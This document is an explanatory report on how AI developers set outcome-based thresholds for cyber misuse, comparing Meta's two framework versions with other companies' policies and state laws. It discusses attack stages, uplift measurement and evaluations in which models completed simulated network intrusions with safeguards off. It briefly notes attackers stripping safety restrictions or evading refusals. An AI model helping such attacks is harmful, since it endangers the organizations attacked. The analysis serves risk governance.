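# Outcome-based thresholds for AI cyber misuse: linking model capabilities to real-world harm through end-to-end attack scenarios

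## Thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities, and how a cyberattack unfolds

An outcome-based threshold, or outcome threshold, is a rule that an AI developer sets for its own models. The developer names a harm that must not happen, describes the attacks that could cause it, and judges how much a model would help someone carry them out. If the model would help too much, the developer has to act before releasing it or training it further. Cyber misuse is the deliberate use of AI to break into computer systems, damage them, or defraud the people who rely on them. There, the harm might be the takeover of a well-protected company's whole network, which is one of the outcomes in Meta's safety framework.

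### Why developers set thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI published the first safety policies of this general type in late 2023. The practice spread in May 2024, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul ("frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose ones). The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024).

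The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024; copy in AGORA) are voluntary. Each signatory promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to check whether its models had crossed them or were close, and to set out in advance what it would do if one did. Signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could bring the risk below the threshold. The commitments leave the form of the threshold open, so a company may define one by what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model.

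Four more companies signed later. By December 2025 twelve developers had published a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. Thresholds also appear in law and official guidance. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

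The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives two reasons in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) for setting thresholds early. The first is that protections against severe risks can take a lot of money and time to build, so a developer needs to know beforehand when it will want them. The second is that safety decisions become ad hoc without preset thresholds. This second reason deserves some weight, because a company that writes its rule after seeing the test results can always write one that its model passes.

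A developer may still release a model that crosses a threshold. Most policies involve two checks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The developer first asks whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if released without extra safeguards. If so, the developer assesses the risk more closely and often adds stronger protections, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, or limiting access. The developer then asks whether the risk that remains with these protections is acceptable. If it is not, the developer holds the model back or stops training it. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. The Forum places Meta's outcome thresholds at the second check, because Meta judges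 a model in the setting in which it plans to release it.

### Four kinds of threshold

The Forum distinguishes thresholds by what the developer measures: computing power, capability, risk or outcome.

A compute threshold is a limit on the computing power used to train a model. For instance, a developer might run a set of hacking tests on every model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Such a threshold is simple to check, and larger training runs have so far tended to produce more capable models. But compute is only loosely linked to dangerous capability, because better training methods can give a small model dangerous skills, while a large model may have only harmless ones. The Frontier Model Forum therefore regards compute as a first filter at best. Its later cyber report, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), suggests using compute to decide which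 models to examine, then comparing each of those with a reference model to see whether its relevant abilities have materially changed.

Capability thresholds, the most common kind, describe something a model can do or help a person do. For example, Amazon's cyber threshold applies to a model that would enable a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive hacking, to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Capabilities like this are easier to measure than risk, and more directly related to harm than computing power is. But capability thresholds leave out the setting in which a model is used. A model's score on a vulnerability-finding test is the same whether its users are security staff or extortionists, and whether or not anyone is defending the systems they would attack.

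A risk threshold sets a numerical limit on the harm itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give a cyber example: an AI system may add at most Y percentage points to the chance that criminals use it to do economic damage of size X. If X is $1 billion and Y is 1, a model that raises the chance of such an attack in a given year from 4% to 6% is over the limit. Of the thresholds listed, this kind is tied most directly to what people care about. Aviation regulators already set an accepted probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have long records of flights and failures. Frontier AI has no comparable history, it may fail in new ways, and much depends on how people and institutions respond. A developer could adopt the rule above and still have no reliable way to tell whether its model raised the chance of an attack to 6% or only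 to 4.1%.

An outcome threshold also starts from the harm, but the developer does not have to estimate a probability. It consists of a set of intolerable outcomes and a set of threat scenarios, which describe who attacks what, by which steps, with what resources and to what effect. A developer might choose a week-long shutdown of a hospital group's computers as the outcome, describe how a ransomware gang could cause it, and test how much of the gang's work a model could do. The developer can then grade the model as medium, high or critical according to how much closer it would bring the gang to causing the shutdown.

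Outcome thresholds are especially attractive in cybersecurity because almost every skill there is dual-use. The ability to find a flaw in a program helps both people who want to repair it and people who want to exploit it. Under an outcome threshold, a skill counts against the model only to the extent that it helps produce the harm. However, the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that "comprehensive and realistic scenarios can be challenging to define and evaluate." No list of scenarios is complete, so a model that looks safe on every listed scenario may be dangerous on an unlisted one. Scenarios are also hard to make realistic, because test networks lack the tired night-shift staff and forgotten old servers of real ones. Even a good scenario is expensive to test, because someone has to build the whole setting in which the attack would take place.

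By the Forum's count, as of January 2026, five of its six members used capability thresholds for cyber risk and only Meta used outcome thresholds. The two categories overlap, however. Google DeepMind's threshold, which the Forum classes as a capability threshold, depends on whether a model adds expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's "High" level, also classed under capability, covers automated attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets, which is close to Meta's wording. The more useful difference is that with an outcome threshold, the developer defines the harm first and then works out what the model would have to contribute.

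### The stages of an intrusion

That backward reasoning requires knowing how an attack proceeds. Security specialists divide an attack into a series of stages, called the attack chain or kill chain. Published versions divide it differently. Developers often draw on the Cyber Kill Chain, a model from the defense company Lockheed Martin, and on MITRE ATT&CK, a catalog of attackers' tactics and techniques. For this section, five stages are enough.

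An attacker wants to steal unpublished product designs from a fictional maker of laboratory instruments with 400 employees. The designs are the company's most valuable possession. During *reconnaissance*, the attacker learns which systems the company runs and who works there. *Initial access* is the attacker's first way in, perhaps through one employee's account or one computer. This access gives the attacker only an ordinary user's rights, so the next step is to gain an administrator's rights, which is called *privilege escalation*. In *lateral movement*, the attacker moves from the first computer to others until reaching one that holds the designs. The last stage is the *objective*, which here is to copy the designs and get them out of the network. A ransomware gang's objective would instead be to lock the company's files and demand payment.

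The theft happens only at the end. An attacker who gets stuck at privilege escalation, or whom the company's staff notice during lateral movement, may cost the firm some anxious days and a bill for the cleanup, but the designs stay where they are. A little arithmetic makes the point clearer. If p₁ to p₅ are the chances of getting through each stage, given success at the stages before it, the chance that a single attempt succeeds is

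P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅.

With invented values of 0.9 for reconnaissance, 0.3 for initial access, 0.5 for privilege escalation, 0.5 for lateral movement and 0.6 for the objective, P is about 4%. An AI model that made reconnaissance perfect and changed nothing else would raise P to 4.5%, an increase the company would hardly notice. Initial access is the bottleneck, the stage that most limits the attacker's success, so a model that made only that stage perfect would raise P to 13.5%, more than three times the starting figure, though most attempts would still fail.

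Even a 4% chance of success per attempt is dangerous when attempts take little effort. An attacker who tries 1,000 such companies can expect about 40 successes, so a model that reduces the effort per attempt could do a great deal of harm without improving the odds at any stage.

### Terms and tests

*Uplift is* the improvement an attacker gains from a model over what they could do without it. The *baseline* is the tools and resources the attacker is assumed to have without the model, such as search engines and existing hacking software. In the example above, a model that raises the chance of initial access from 0.3 to 0.5 gives uplift at that stage, and 0.3 is the baseline rate. The choice of baseline can determine whether a model is judged dangerous. If a developer compares each new model only with models already on the market, each release may appear to add little risk while the total risk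 keeps rising. The Frontier Model Forum calls this problem "risk creep".

Thresholds also repeatedly refer to zero-days and hardened targets. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so no fix exists. Nearly every member of the Frontier Model Forum treats a model's ability to discover zero-days as a major marker of danger. A *hardened target* is a system that its owner has patched, configured and monitored to a high security standard. That standard is unsettled, as the Forum found only limited agreement on what counts as best practice.

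Testers often begin assessing a model's abilities with a *capture-the-flag challenge* (CTF), a self-contained hacking exercise that the model solves by finding a hidden string of text. CTFs are easy to score, but the model is told exactly what to find, and its training data may include published solutions. A *cyber range* is a simulated network in which testers can safely run an attack with several stages. It is much closer to the intrusion at the instrument maker, but many ranges have no defenders, who are one of the main reasons real attacks fail.

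### Cyber capability in 2026

Models made rapid progress on cyber ranges during 2026. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range, a better-protected network with no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

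AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, and no security team was there to respond. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking in from outside, as Help Net Security reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The runs are therefore better evidence about the later stages of an attack than about initial access. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

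Attackers are also using AI outside the laboratory. The Jakarta Post reported on 2 December 2026 that separate AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department (*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

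## How an outcome threshold is written

Meta first set out its outcome thresholds in version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025 (Meta, 2025), and replaced it with version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 7 April 2026. The method is much the same in both, but Meta rewrote most of the wording that determines whether a model crosses a threshold and what happens if it does.

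### From a harm to a risk level

Meta's experts, sometimes joined by outside specialists, write one or more threat scenarios for each outcome the company wants to prevent. For each scenario, they list the abilities a model would need, called *enabling capabilities*. Testers measure those capabilities, and Meta uses the results to rate the model's risk as moderate, high or critical. The rating determines whether Meta may release the model and, if it is critical, whether Meta may continue developing it.

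In 2025, for example, the first cyber outcome was the automated takeover of a corporate network that follows best security practice. In the scenario, an AI system carries out every stage of the attack, then steals the company's most valuable intellectual property or holds its systems to ransom, either quickly or for much less than the black-market price. The example given of an enabling capability was solving complex capture-the-flag challenges as well as a professional. A model that could do this would face further tests to establish whether it could carry out the scenario. Otherwise, its training could continue as before.

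The last step takes a good deal of human judgment. In 2025 Meta acknowledged that evaluation science could not yet produce a definitive number for uplift, so experts deliberated and senior managers approved the result. Under version 2, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the level, usually based on tests of the model without its safeguards.

Outsiders would find the published scenarios hard to check. Meta withholds the steps and tasks while it works out how to balance transparency against security. It also says that its scenarios distinguish between attackers with high and low skill, but the published cyber scenarios don't specify an attacker in either version. The chemical and biological scenarios do, with one covering small groups with low or moderate skill and another covering a well-resourced group of experts. Readers can't tell whether the cyber scenarios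 involve a lone beginner, a ransomware gang or an intelligence service, and a model may help one of them far more than another.

### The four criteria for including an outcome

Meta considers an outcome only if it is plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable.

An outcome is *plausible* if Meta can trace a causal path to it and define at least one scenario along that path that testers can simulate. The term is a little misleading, because it excludes harms that nobody knows how to simulate, however likely they are.

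*Catastrophic* means that the effects would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible. Meta attaches no numbers to this.

*Net new* means that nobody can currently bring about the outcome as described, at that scale, by that attacker or for that cost. In 2025 Meta compared against "existing tools and resources", which already included AI models. If a rival company had released a model that let a small gang take over corporate networks cheaply, that outcome would have been achievable with existing tools, and Meta could have dropped it from the list just as it became a real danger. Version 2 fixes this by comparing with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". The problem partly remains in testing, because Meta still defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who may use existing AI models.

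An outcome is *instantaneous or irremediable* if people feel its effects at once, or if no feasible remedy could prevent them. The theft of a secret design fits well, because nobody can make the design secret again. Fraud fits less well, because a long-running scam takes money from its victims over weeks or months, and a bank can sometimes freeze a transfer before the money disappears. Meta still includes large-scale fraud, though it says in version 2 that it handles more gradual or partly repairable harms through other safety processes.

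OpenAI applies a very similar filter to capabilities. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company tracks a capability only if the danger it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible.

### The cyber outcomes in 2025 and 2026

Both versions contain three cyber outcomes, each with one threat scenario.

| | Version 1.1 (2025) | Version 2 (2026) |
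|---|---|---|
| **Cyber 1: outcome** | Automated takeover, from start to finish, of a corporate network that follows best security practice | A much easier or cheaper cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
| **Cyber 1: scenario** | AI completes the whole attack on a fully patched network, quickly or for far less than the black-market price | AI contributes substantially to the compromise of a network with security typical of its class, for much less money or time than without frontier AI |
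| **Cyber 2: outcome** | Automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them | Automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software, with large-scale casualties or significant financial loss as the result |
| **Cyber 2: scenario** | The flaws would take expert teams a month or more to find on average, and the software has every best-practice protection | The flaws are equally hard to find, but the software need not have every protection |
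| **Cyber 3: outcome** | Widespread economic damage through large-scale, long-running fraud and scams | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss through large-scale, long-running fraud, extortion and scams |
| **Cyber 3: scenario** | AI runs the whole scam, from winning the victim's trust to moving the money | Scams grow greatly in scale because AI automates one or more parts of them |

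The first two outcomes Meta listed in 2025 were technical events late in an attack, not the harm that may follow. An intruder who takes over a network may go on to ruin the company, or may look around and leave. Version 2 defines outcomes by the harm itself, in casualties and money, so in this respect it is closer to what Meta had set out to do.

The changes make the threshold easier to meet in one way and harder in another. Suppose the instrument maker whose designs an attacker wants to steal has ordinary security. Most of its computers have the latest updates, but some old servers do not, and nobody watches the network at night. Under the 2025 wording of Cyber 1, a model that stole the designs unaided would not have met the description, because the company fell short of best practice. Under the 2026 wording, the company's security is good enough to count, but the theft has to cause "significant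 financial loss", and Meta gives no amount. Losing designs worth $20 million would be severe for a firm with 400 employees but negligible for a car manufacturer.

Conversely, a model that took over a very well defended network but did little damage would have satisfied the 2025 outcome and might not satisfy the current one. On balance, the current outcome is probably easier to satisfy, because ordinary networks are much more common than very well defended ones and Meta has to judge only whether the model could contribute to such a loss.

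Version 2 also relaxes the requirement for full automation. Long-running scams, in which a fraudster may spend weeks pretending to be a friend or lover before suggesting a fake investment, involve several jobs: finding victims, writing to them, running false accounts and moving the money. In 2025 the scenario required AI to do all of these. Now AI need only automate some of them, if this greatly increases the scale of the fraud. The change is sensible because a gang that could write to a hundred times as many people could do far more harm even if it still moved the money by hand.

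The new Cyber 1 applies the test of substantial contribution twice. The scenario already involves an AI system that "substantially contributes" to a compromise, and Meta then judges whether the model could substantially contribute to that scenario. Read literally, a substantial contribution to a substantial contribution would be enough, though Meta presumably doesn't intend this.

### The risk levels and the duty to stop

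Meta also rewrote the conditions for each risk level and the instruction that goes with it.

| Level | Version 1.1 (2025) | Version 2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate** ("moderate or lower" in version 2) | The model gives no significant uplift toward a scenario. *Release* | The model could not substantially contribute to any scenario. *Deploy* |
| **High** | The model gives significant uplift toward a scenario but does not enable anyone to carry it out. *Do not release* | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. *Deploy with mitigations* |
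| **Critical** | The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned setting. *Stop development* | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned setting. *Develop with mitigations* |

"Uniquely enable" was a very demanding condition. In 2025 Meta explained that a model met it only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose that two companies release equally capable models in the same month, and that a gang can use either to take over a network. Neither model is critical, because the gang would use the other if one were unavailable, even though the attack was impossible before the models existed. "Substantially contribute", which Meta now defines as being "a material factor", would cover both.

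Meta's change log presents the new phrase as the main standard for both the high and the critical level. It changes the high level less than this suggests, because the 2025 condition there was already "significant uplift". The larger change is at the critical level, but it applies only to development. A model is now critical if it could substantially contribute to a scenario during its development, for instance while engineers are training it or building tools around it. The old phrase still applies to deployment, where a model is critical only if it would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned setting. Meta chooses that setting, so it can sometimes keep a model out of the critical level by planning a narrower release.

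The 2025 framework also made a reasoning error. Each scenario described an essential part of the path to the outcome, and Meta argued that if a model could not uniquely enable that part, nobody could use the model to bring about the outcome. But an attacker may get past that part another way. A gang that has bought stolen passwords for the instrument maker's network does not need a model to break in, but it may still gain a great deal from one that is good at lateral movement. Version 2 drops Meta's argument, and the gang's model could count as a substantial contributor.

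Meta's commitment to stop development is weaker than it was in version 1.1, though it was never absolute. Under that version, Meta would pause development if a model appeared to uniquely enable a scenario. It would then try to reduce the risk to moderate and look for any remaining barrier between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found one, it would add the barrier to the framework as a new scenario and retest the model, which could then move down to high risk. If it found none, it would not develop the model further until it had identified adequate safeguards.

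Version 2 replaces "Stop development" with "Develop with mitigations", but its main text and its table of risk levels set different conditions for continuing. In the main text, Meta promises to continue only if it has completed its risk assessments and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower, so it would still have to halt development of any model whose safeguards were not ready. The table gives managers much more freedom because it allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which Meta does not define.

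The instruction at the high level changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", but this matters less because under both versions Meta has to reduce the risk to moderate before releasing the model.

Together, these changes mean that more models can reach the critical level, but the consequences for Meta are lighter when one does. In version 2, Meta promises to justify each modification in the change log, but the entry for version 2 describes the changes without giving reasons for them.

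### How other companies and lawmakers word the limit

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is the closest to Meta's. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) sets the limit at enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale". The Frontier Model Forum counts this as a capability threshold, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as outcome-based because the amount of additional harm triggers it. Google DeepMind seems to agree with the Forum, since version 3.1 (April 2026) puts cyber under the heading "Misuse Capability Levels". However, the threshold's wording supports the outcome-based classification, because it specifies a harm and a contribution to it but no particular skill. The wording is even vaguer than Meta's because it has no scenario.

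OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is about capabilities that create new risks of severe harm, but its two cyber levels describe only what a model can do, not what victims would lose. A model is at the "High" level if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches "Critical" if it can develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels for many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and execute new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

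One advantage of this approach is speed. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. With an outcome threshold, the company would also have had to judge how much harm those capabilities could cause.

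Anthropic never settled on a cyber threshold. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it expressed concern about models that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated and destructive cyberattacks, but wrote that the exact threshold and the necessary safeguards were not yet clear. According to Anterola and colleagues, version 3.0 of February 2026 dropped the category without resolving the question, although Anthropic continues to test for cyber capabilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic has a separate compliance framework with risk tiers for AI-enabled cyber offenses, but does not treat those tiers as explicit thresholds.

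A few smaller developers have used numbers. Jackson and colleagues cite Magic, whose 2024 policy set a limit at a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's cost of discovering new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. They also cite xAI, which defines a catastrophic malicious use as one that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. An outcome threshold needs to measure both the attacker's savings, as Magic's number does, and the harm to victims, as xAI's does. Meta's threshold describes these as "significantly less cost and/or time" and "significant financial loss".

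The two American state laws on frontier AI, California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are more exact about harm. According to Anterola and colleagues, both concern risks of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. "Materially contributing" is very close to the "material factor" in Meta's 2026 definition. The European Union's Code of Practice instead lets each developer define its own tiers, so two signatories may set their thresholds at different amounts of harm.

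Exact figures can also cause problems. The California law counts property damage from a single incident, as Anterola and colleagues note, and cyber harm often consists of many moderate losses. If an attacker used a model to rob 40 companies like the instrument maker, costing each one $30 million, the total would be $1.2 billion, but no single theft would come near $1 billion. The law's coverage would depend on whether a court regarded the campaign as one incident, while Meta's vaguer phrase could easily cover it.

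Anterola and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 penalizes a developer for failing to follow its own framework. A developer does not break the law simply because its model passes the $1 billion mark. The exact wording of a framework therefore matters more than it would in a purely voluntary document, including details such as the mismatch between Meta's text and its table.

### Whether outcomes outlast capabilities

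Meta starts from outcomes mainly because, as it argued in 2025, capabilities will change as the technology develops, while the outcomes worth preventing tend to be more enduring. It repeated this argument fourteen months later in version 2, although it had by then rewritten all three cyber outcomes.

Although this seems to count against the claim, the details give some support to a narrower one, that descriptions of harm to people go out of date more slowly than descriptions of technical feats. Cyber 3, which was about economic damage from the beginning, changed the least. Cyber 1 and Cyber 2 changed much more, and most of what Meta removed was technical: best-practice protection, multi-factor authentication, and the race between attackers and defenders to patch a flaw. The enabling capabilities also became more ambitious, going from solving capture-the-flag challenges to conducting undetected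 intrusions in large corporate networks. A single revision by a single company is not much evidence, and even if the narrower claim is right, a threshold will last longer only if it describes a harm, not a technical feat labelled "outcome".

Some of this durability comes from vagueness. "Significant financial loss" won't become obsolete, because it doesn't commit Meta to any amount. Meta's stated aim has shifted accordingly, from a "precise and somewhat durable set of thresholds" in 2025 to a framework that is "durable and appropriately scoped" now. A dollar figure would need occasional adjustment for inflation, but that seems worthwhile for the sake of a clear threshold.

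### Whether the difference survives testing

A skeptic may object that an outcome threshold becomes a capability threshold once someone tests a model against it. Testers can't run an experiment that ends in large-scale casualties, so they measure skills instead. Under version 2, Meta starts with simple hacking exercises and, if the model does well enough, moves on to harder ones, such as attacking a simulated network of several machines with standard defenses. OpenAI could use the same network to test whether a model can automate an attack on a reasonably hardened target.

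Harm plays only a small part in these tests. For Cyber 2, Meta looks for working code with which an AI agent exploits a critical vulnerability in popular software. Meta calls a vulnerability critical if exploiting it would plausibly lead to widespread casualties or significant financial loss. Whether a vulnerability meets that definition depends on the software and the people who rely on it, so the model only has to demonstrate that it can exploit the vulnerability.

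The work of Anterola and colleagues also supports the objection. They argue that misuse thresholds should rest on expected harm, and they build a model to estimate it. Yet the lowest threshold they propose for cyber is a test result. An AI model crosses it by completing a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network at a rate distinguishable from zero. They state that this threshold would stand even if their dollar estimates changed.

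I would not conclude from this that the two kinds of threshold are the same.

The same test result can mean different things under an automation threshold and an outcome threshold. Suppose that a model fails on the simulated network because it sets off alarms, but a ransomware gang uses it to shut down a hospital group, with people stepping in whenever the model gets stuck. The model still would not meet a threshold that requires automated attacks. Under an outcome threshold, the developer has evidence that its test was wrong, because the model contributed to the kind of harm that the threshold is meant to prevent.

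The same flexibility can work in the developer's favor. A company whose model succeeds on the simulated network can argue that real defenders would have stopped the attack and that no catastrophe would follow. Version 1.1 allowed for this by letting Meta move a model down from critical to high after finding another barrier. An outcome threshold therefore gives a developer better grounds for correcting a flawed test but also more opportunities to explain away a sound one, and the two are hard to tell apart at the time of the test.

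### Whether Meta set the bar too high

Before version 2 appeared, Jackson and colleagues criticized Meta's scenario of a takeover of a fully patched network with state-of-the-art security. They considered such a takeover unlikely and thought it would require several further advances in AI. They warned that a developer who concentrates on it may overlook how AI is changing more common attacks.

The probability looks higher now that two OpenAI models have solved the AI Security Institute's best-protected test network, though no defenders were present. But the warning about common attacks still applies. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to extort 17 organizations within a month. People were heavily involved in directing the operation, so it would not have matched the complete automation in Meta's 2025 scenario, no matter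 how much the victims lost.

OpenAI's thresholds have drawn similar complaints. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the Critical level "extremely high" and points out that AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates their work. Either kind of threshold can evidently be set too high.

The text of version 2 addresses much of the criticism. It now requires only that the target have typical security and that the model contribute substantially. Meta has also added more ordinary skills to its examples of enabling capabilities, including personalized phishing on a massive scale and malware that evades common detection tools. One of its harder tests is whether a model can automate any single stage that currently holds attackers back.

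Other parts of the document do not yet match the revised scenario. The first enabling capability under Cyber 1 is still the ability to conduct whole intrusions in "hardened" networks without detection, although the scenario no longer involves a hardened target. Meta's example of a result that would make a model high-risk under Cyber 1 is a complete attack on a simulated corporate network that triggers no alerts. A model that doubled the speed of a human gang, and set off an alarm whenever it worked alone, would seem to fit Meta's definition of a substantial contribution but could fall short of that example.

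## How much a model adds for a given attacker

Whether a model contributes substantially to an attack depends on what the attacker could have done without it. Every outcome threshold therefore requires comparing how the same attacker, with the same goal, resources and target, would do with and without the model. Researchers call the extra danger from the model its *marginal risk*. Nobody can observe both outcomes for a real attack, so developers must estimate the difference from experiments, expert judgment or tests of the model alone.

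### Four kinds of gain

A model may make each attempt more likely to succeed, make it cheaper or faster, let the attacker try more often, or let the attacker succeed against better-defended targets. Two models can rank differently depending on which gain a developer measures. Suppose a gang has 200 working hours a month and can choose between two models (all figures are invented).

| | No model | Model A | Model B |
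|---|---|---|---|
| **Hours per attempt** | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| **Attempts per month** | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| **Chance of success against an ordinary firm** | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| **Expected successes against ordinary firms per month** | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **Chance of success against a well-defended bank** | 0% | 5% | 0% |

A test that counts successes in a fixed number of tries would rank A as more dangerous and show no uplift from B. But B produces more victims among ordinary firms. If the gang used A only against banks, it could expect to break into one every two months. With B, it could expect to break into ten ordinary firms in the same time. A would then be more dangerous only if breaking into one bank did more harm than breaking into ten ordinary firms.

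Saving time doesn't always lead to more attacks, either. If the gang can launder the proceeds of only two attacks a month, most of B's advantage disappears.

### What to compare the model with

Measuring how much a model adds requires specifying which tools the attacker would have without it, and as of what date. Developers have made different choices for biological weapons, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources available in 2023, and Amazon and Meta with whatever was publicly available at the time of the test. The same options exist for cyber misuse, and a developer that chooses current tools also has to decide whether to include rival companies' models and *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run.

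A moving baseline can lead to risk creep. Suppose a novice had a 5% chance of completing a particular intrusion in 2023, and the best new model raised that chance to 15% in 2024, 25% in 2025 and 35% in 2026. A developer that allows up to 15 percentage points of uplift would never cross its threshold if it compared each model with the one before, because it would measure only 10 points each year. Yet the novice's chance of success would have increased sevenfold. The 2025 model would have crossed the threshold if the developer had used the fixed 2023 baseline, since the uplift would have been 20 points.

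A fixed baseline has the opposite fault, since it can flag models that add nothing to what attackers already have. Suppose the 35% model of 2026 has open weights, and another company then finishes a weaker model that would give the novice a 25% chance. The weaker model exceeds the limit when measured against the 2023 baseline, but withholding it would not hinder attackers, who can already use the stronger one. Eventually almost every new model would cross the threshold, so the threshold would no longer help a developer decide which models need special protection. The old baseline also becomes hard to reproduce as networks change and many participants forget how to work without AI.

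Open-weight models permanently raise the baseline, because nobody can recall the weights once thousands of people have copied them. They also follow the leading models fairly closely. On a simulated 32-step corporate attack, UK AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months before it.

Testers also need to specify the software around the model. When the consultancy Booz Allen ranked 18 models by their ability to attack networks, Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th. But it rivalled the top-ranked model, Claude Mythos, once Booz Allen connected it to an attack harness, software that gives a model hacking tools and keeps it on task (The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*). An attacker who already has an older model may therefore gain more from a harness than from a newer model, and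 a baseline that lists only models would not account for this.

Meta's 2026 rule for selecting outcomes compares a model with existing tools but excludes general-purpose AI, which is a reasonable compromise. The baseline includes new hacking tools as they appear but not earlier AI models, so the gains from successive models still count. However, this comparison doesn't show whether withholding a particular model would make a difference, so developers would do well to report uplift over current AI models too.

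### Novices, criminals and states

The same model can be nearly useless to one attacker and decisive for another. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder and the harmful outcome to a gate at some height. A novice starts near the bottom, while a state program already has most of the rungs, so a model's usefulness depends on whether it supplies the rungs the attacker is missing.

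Novices have the most to learn from a model, but they can also fail in the most ways. An explanation of how to break into a network helps them little if they can't tell why a command has failed. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) reports that novices using AI reached expert-level comprehension in reverse engineering, which means figuring out how a finished program operates. In the same study, AI worked worst for finding vulnerabilities, because false alarms damaged both trust and performance.

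Moderately skilled criminals can already run common attacks and often know how to make money from a break-in. They are probably limited mainly by time and staff, so they may gain most from a model like B, whose benefit would barely show in a test of success rates. They may also turn a small improvement into harm sooner than a novice could, because they have less to learn.

State groups employ specialists, so a model has to be very good before it can add to what they know. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in 2023 models handled cyber tasks at the level of an apprentice with under a year's experience, and in 2025 they first completed tasks that typically require more than ten years' experience. A state group could use a weaker model for routine work, but the more worrying gain would be access to hardened targets. That gain is hard to measure because outsiders don't know what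 tools such a group already has.

Testers also need to use a version of the model that each attacker could realistically obtain. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) suggests assuming that sophisticated attackers can remove a model's safety restrictions, while less sophisticated ones rely on easily available tools and common tricks for getting around refusals.

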